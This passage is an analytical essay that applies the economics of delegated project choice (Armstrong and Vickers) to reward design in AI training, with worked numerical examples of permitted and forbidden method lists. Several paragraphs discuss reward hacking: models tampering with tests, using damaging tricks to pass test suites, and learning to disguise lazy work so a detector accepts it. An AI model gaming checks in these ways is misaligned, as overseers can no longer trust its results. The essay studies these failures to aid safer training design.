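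Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment and deterministic policies, and they consider which policies earn the most reward, not whether training would find them. Their examples are not rare exceptions. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, some sets had no suitable reward in nearly every setting. Sets of very different policies were harder to express. A rule can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for a developer who trains on thousands of environments.

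### Choosing what an agent may choose from

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, the economists Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a similar problem in organisations. A principal decides which projects to permit, and an agent with different preferences picks one of them. The principal can check the chosen project but can't see which others were available. The idea came from merger policy, where a regulator sees only the merger that a firm proposes, and the firm may have passed over one better for the public.

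Suppose an agent has a lazy method that is always available and worth 1 to the principal, and a thorough method that is available 60% of the time and worth 5. The agent prefers the lazy method. If the principal permits both, the agent always uses the lazy one and the principal gets 1. If she permits only the thorough one, she gets 5 in 60% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.

| Thorough method available | Permit both | Permit only the thorough method |
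|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.5 |

The strict rule does better when the thorough method is available in more than 20% of cases, a threshold equal to the lazy method's value divided by the thorough one's. But it also rejects a useful method in the 40% of cases where nothing better exists. If the favourite method is worthless or harmful, as test tampering is, the principal should forbid it however rare the alternative.

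In the working-paper version of their article, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) prove that the principal should forbid some projects she would benefit from if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from. The proof assumes that projects are independent draws from a known distribution and that the principal can commit to her rule. Under further conditions, she should permit a smaller share of possible projects as the agent gets more to choose from.

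In one of their examples, a project's value to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its value to the principal anything from −1 to 1. The principal cares only about her own value. If the agent has two projects to choose from on average, she should permit a project worth 1 to the agent only if it is worth at least 0.33 to her. With ten projects on average, that minimum rises to 0.71. By analogy, a designer may need stricter rules as models can find more ways of doing a task.

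Accepting a project only some of the time can work better for the principal than banning it. *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a short note inspired by this work, describes an agent who values its favourite project at 9 and the other at 7. If the principal accepts the favourite only half the time, proposing it is worth 4.5 to the agent on average, so the agent proposes the other project whenever that one is available. With the lazy and thorough methods above, the principal would get 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.2. This works only if the agent can't try again after a rejection.

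The advice changes when the agent has to work to find projects. Armstrong and Vickers show that the principal may then do best to permit some projects that harm her, because a stricter rule would give the agent less reason to search. StitchCUDA gives lazy GPU programs some reward for a similar reason.

### Adding a method nobody listed

In this economic model, the principal sorts every possible project in advance, so forbidding a project is the same as not permitting it. The model can be used to decide how strict a rule should be, but it doesn't distinguish between listing what is forbidden and listing what is permitted. An example that distinguishes them must include a method the principal never considered.

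Suppose the agent finds such a method in 10% of cases and prefers it to the other two. A permitted list with only the thorough method on it still yields 3, because the agent has to fall back on the thorough method when that is available. A forbidden list with only the lazy method on it yields:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × *x*

where *x* is the average value of the unlisted methods that the agent uses. The forbidden list does better when *x* is above 3 and worse when it is below. How often the agent finds an unlisted method changes the size of the difference but not which list wins.

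If each unlisted method is either a clever shortcut worth 8 or a damaging trick worth −20, *x* equals 3 when about 18% of them are tricks. The forbidden list yields 3.36 if 5% are tricks and 2.1 if 50% are. These percentages apply to the methods the agent uses. As with the 100 ways to pass a test suite, tricks can be much more common among those methods than among all the methods that exist.

### Where training differs from delegation

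The biggest difference is that training changes which methods the model can find. The agent in the example has the thorough method available 60% of the time, whatever the principal permits. In training, if the lazy method is permitted and succeeds more reliably, it becomes more common and the thorough one may disappear. If only the thorough method earns reward, training can make it more common, provided the model sometimes succeeds with it.

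Suppose the model succeeds with the thorough method in 10% of its rollouts. The delegation example would favour permitting both methods, which yields 1, over the strict rule, which yields 0.5. But a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing at least one thorough success, so GRPO usually has a success to reinforce. If training raises the success rate above 20%, the strict rule is better. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups would contain a success, and the model would learn almost nothing under the strict rule. The designer might then start with examples for the model to imitate, because permitting the lazy method first could make it harder to remove later.

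A designer can also reward methods in a way that this principal can't. If the detector can tell the two methods apart, she can reward the thorough method with 5 and the lazy one with 1. A model that responded perfectly would use the thorough method whenever it could and the lazy one otherwise, for an average of 3.4. That is better than the ban, but the model needs to learn which tasks allow the thorough method.

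The principal also never misjudges the project she checks. But a model under training may learn to disguise the lazy method so that the detector always accepts it as thorough. The strict rule would then yield 1 instead of 3.
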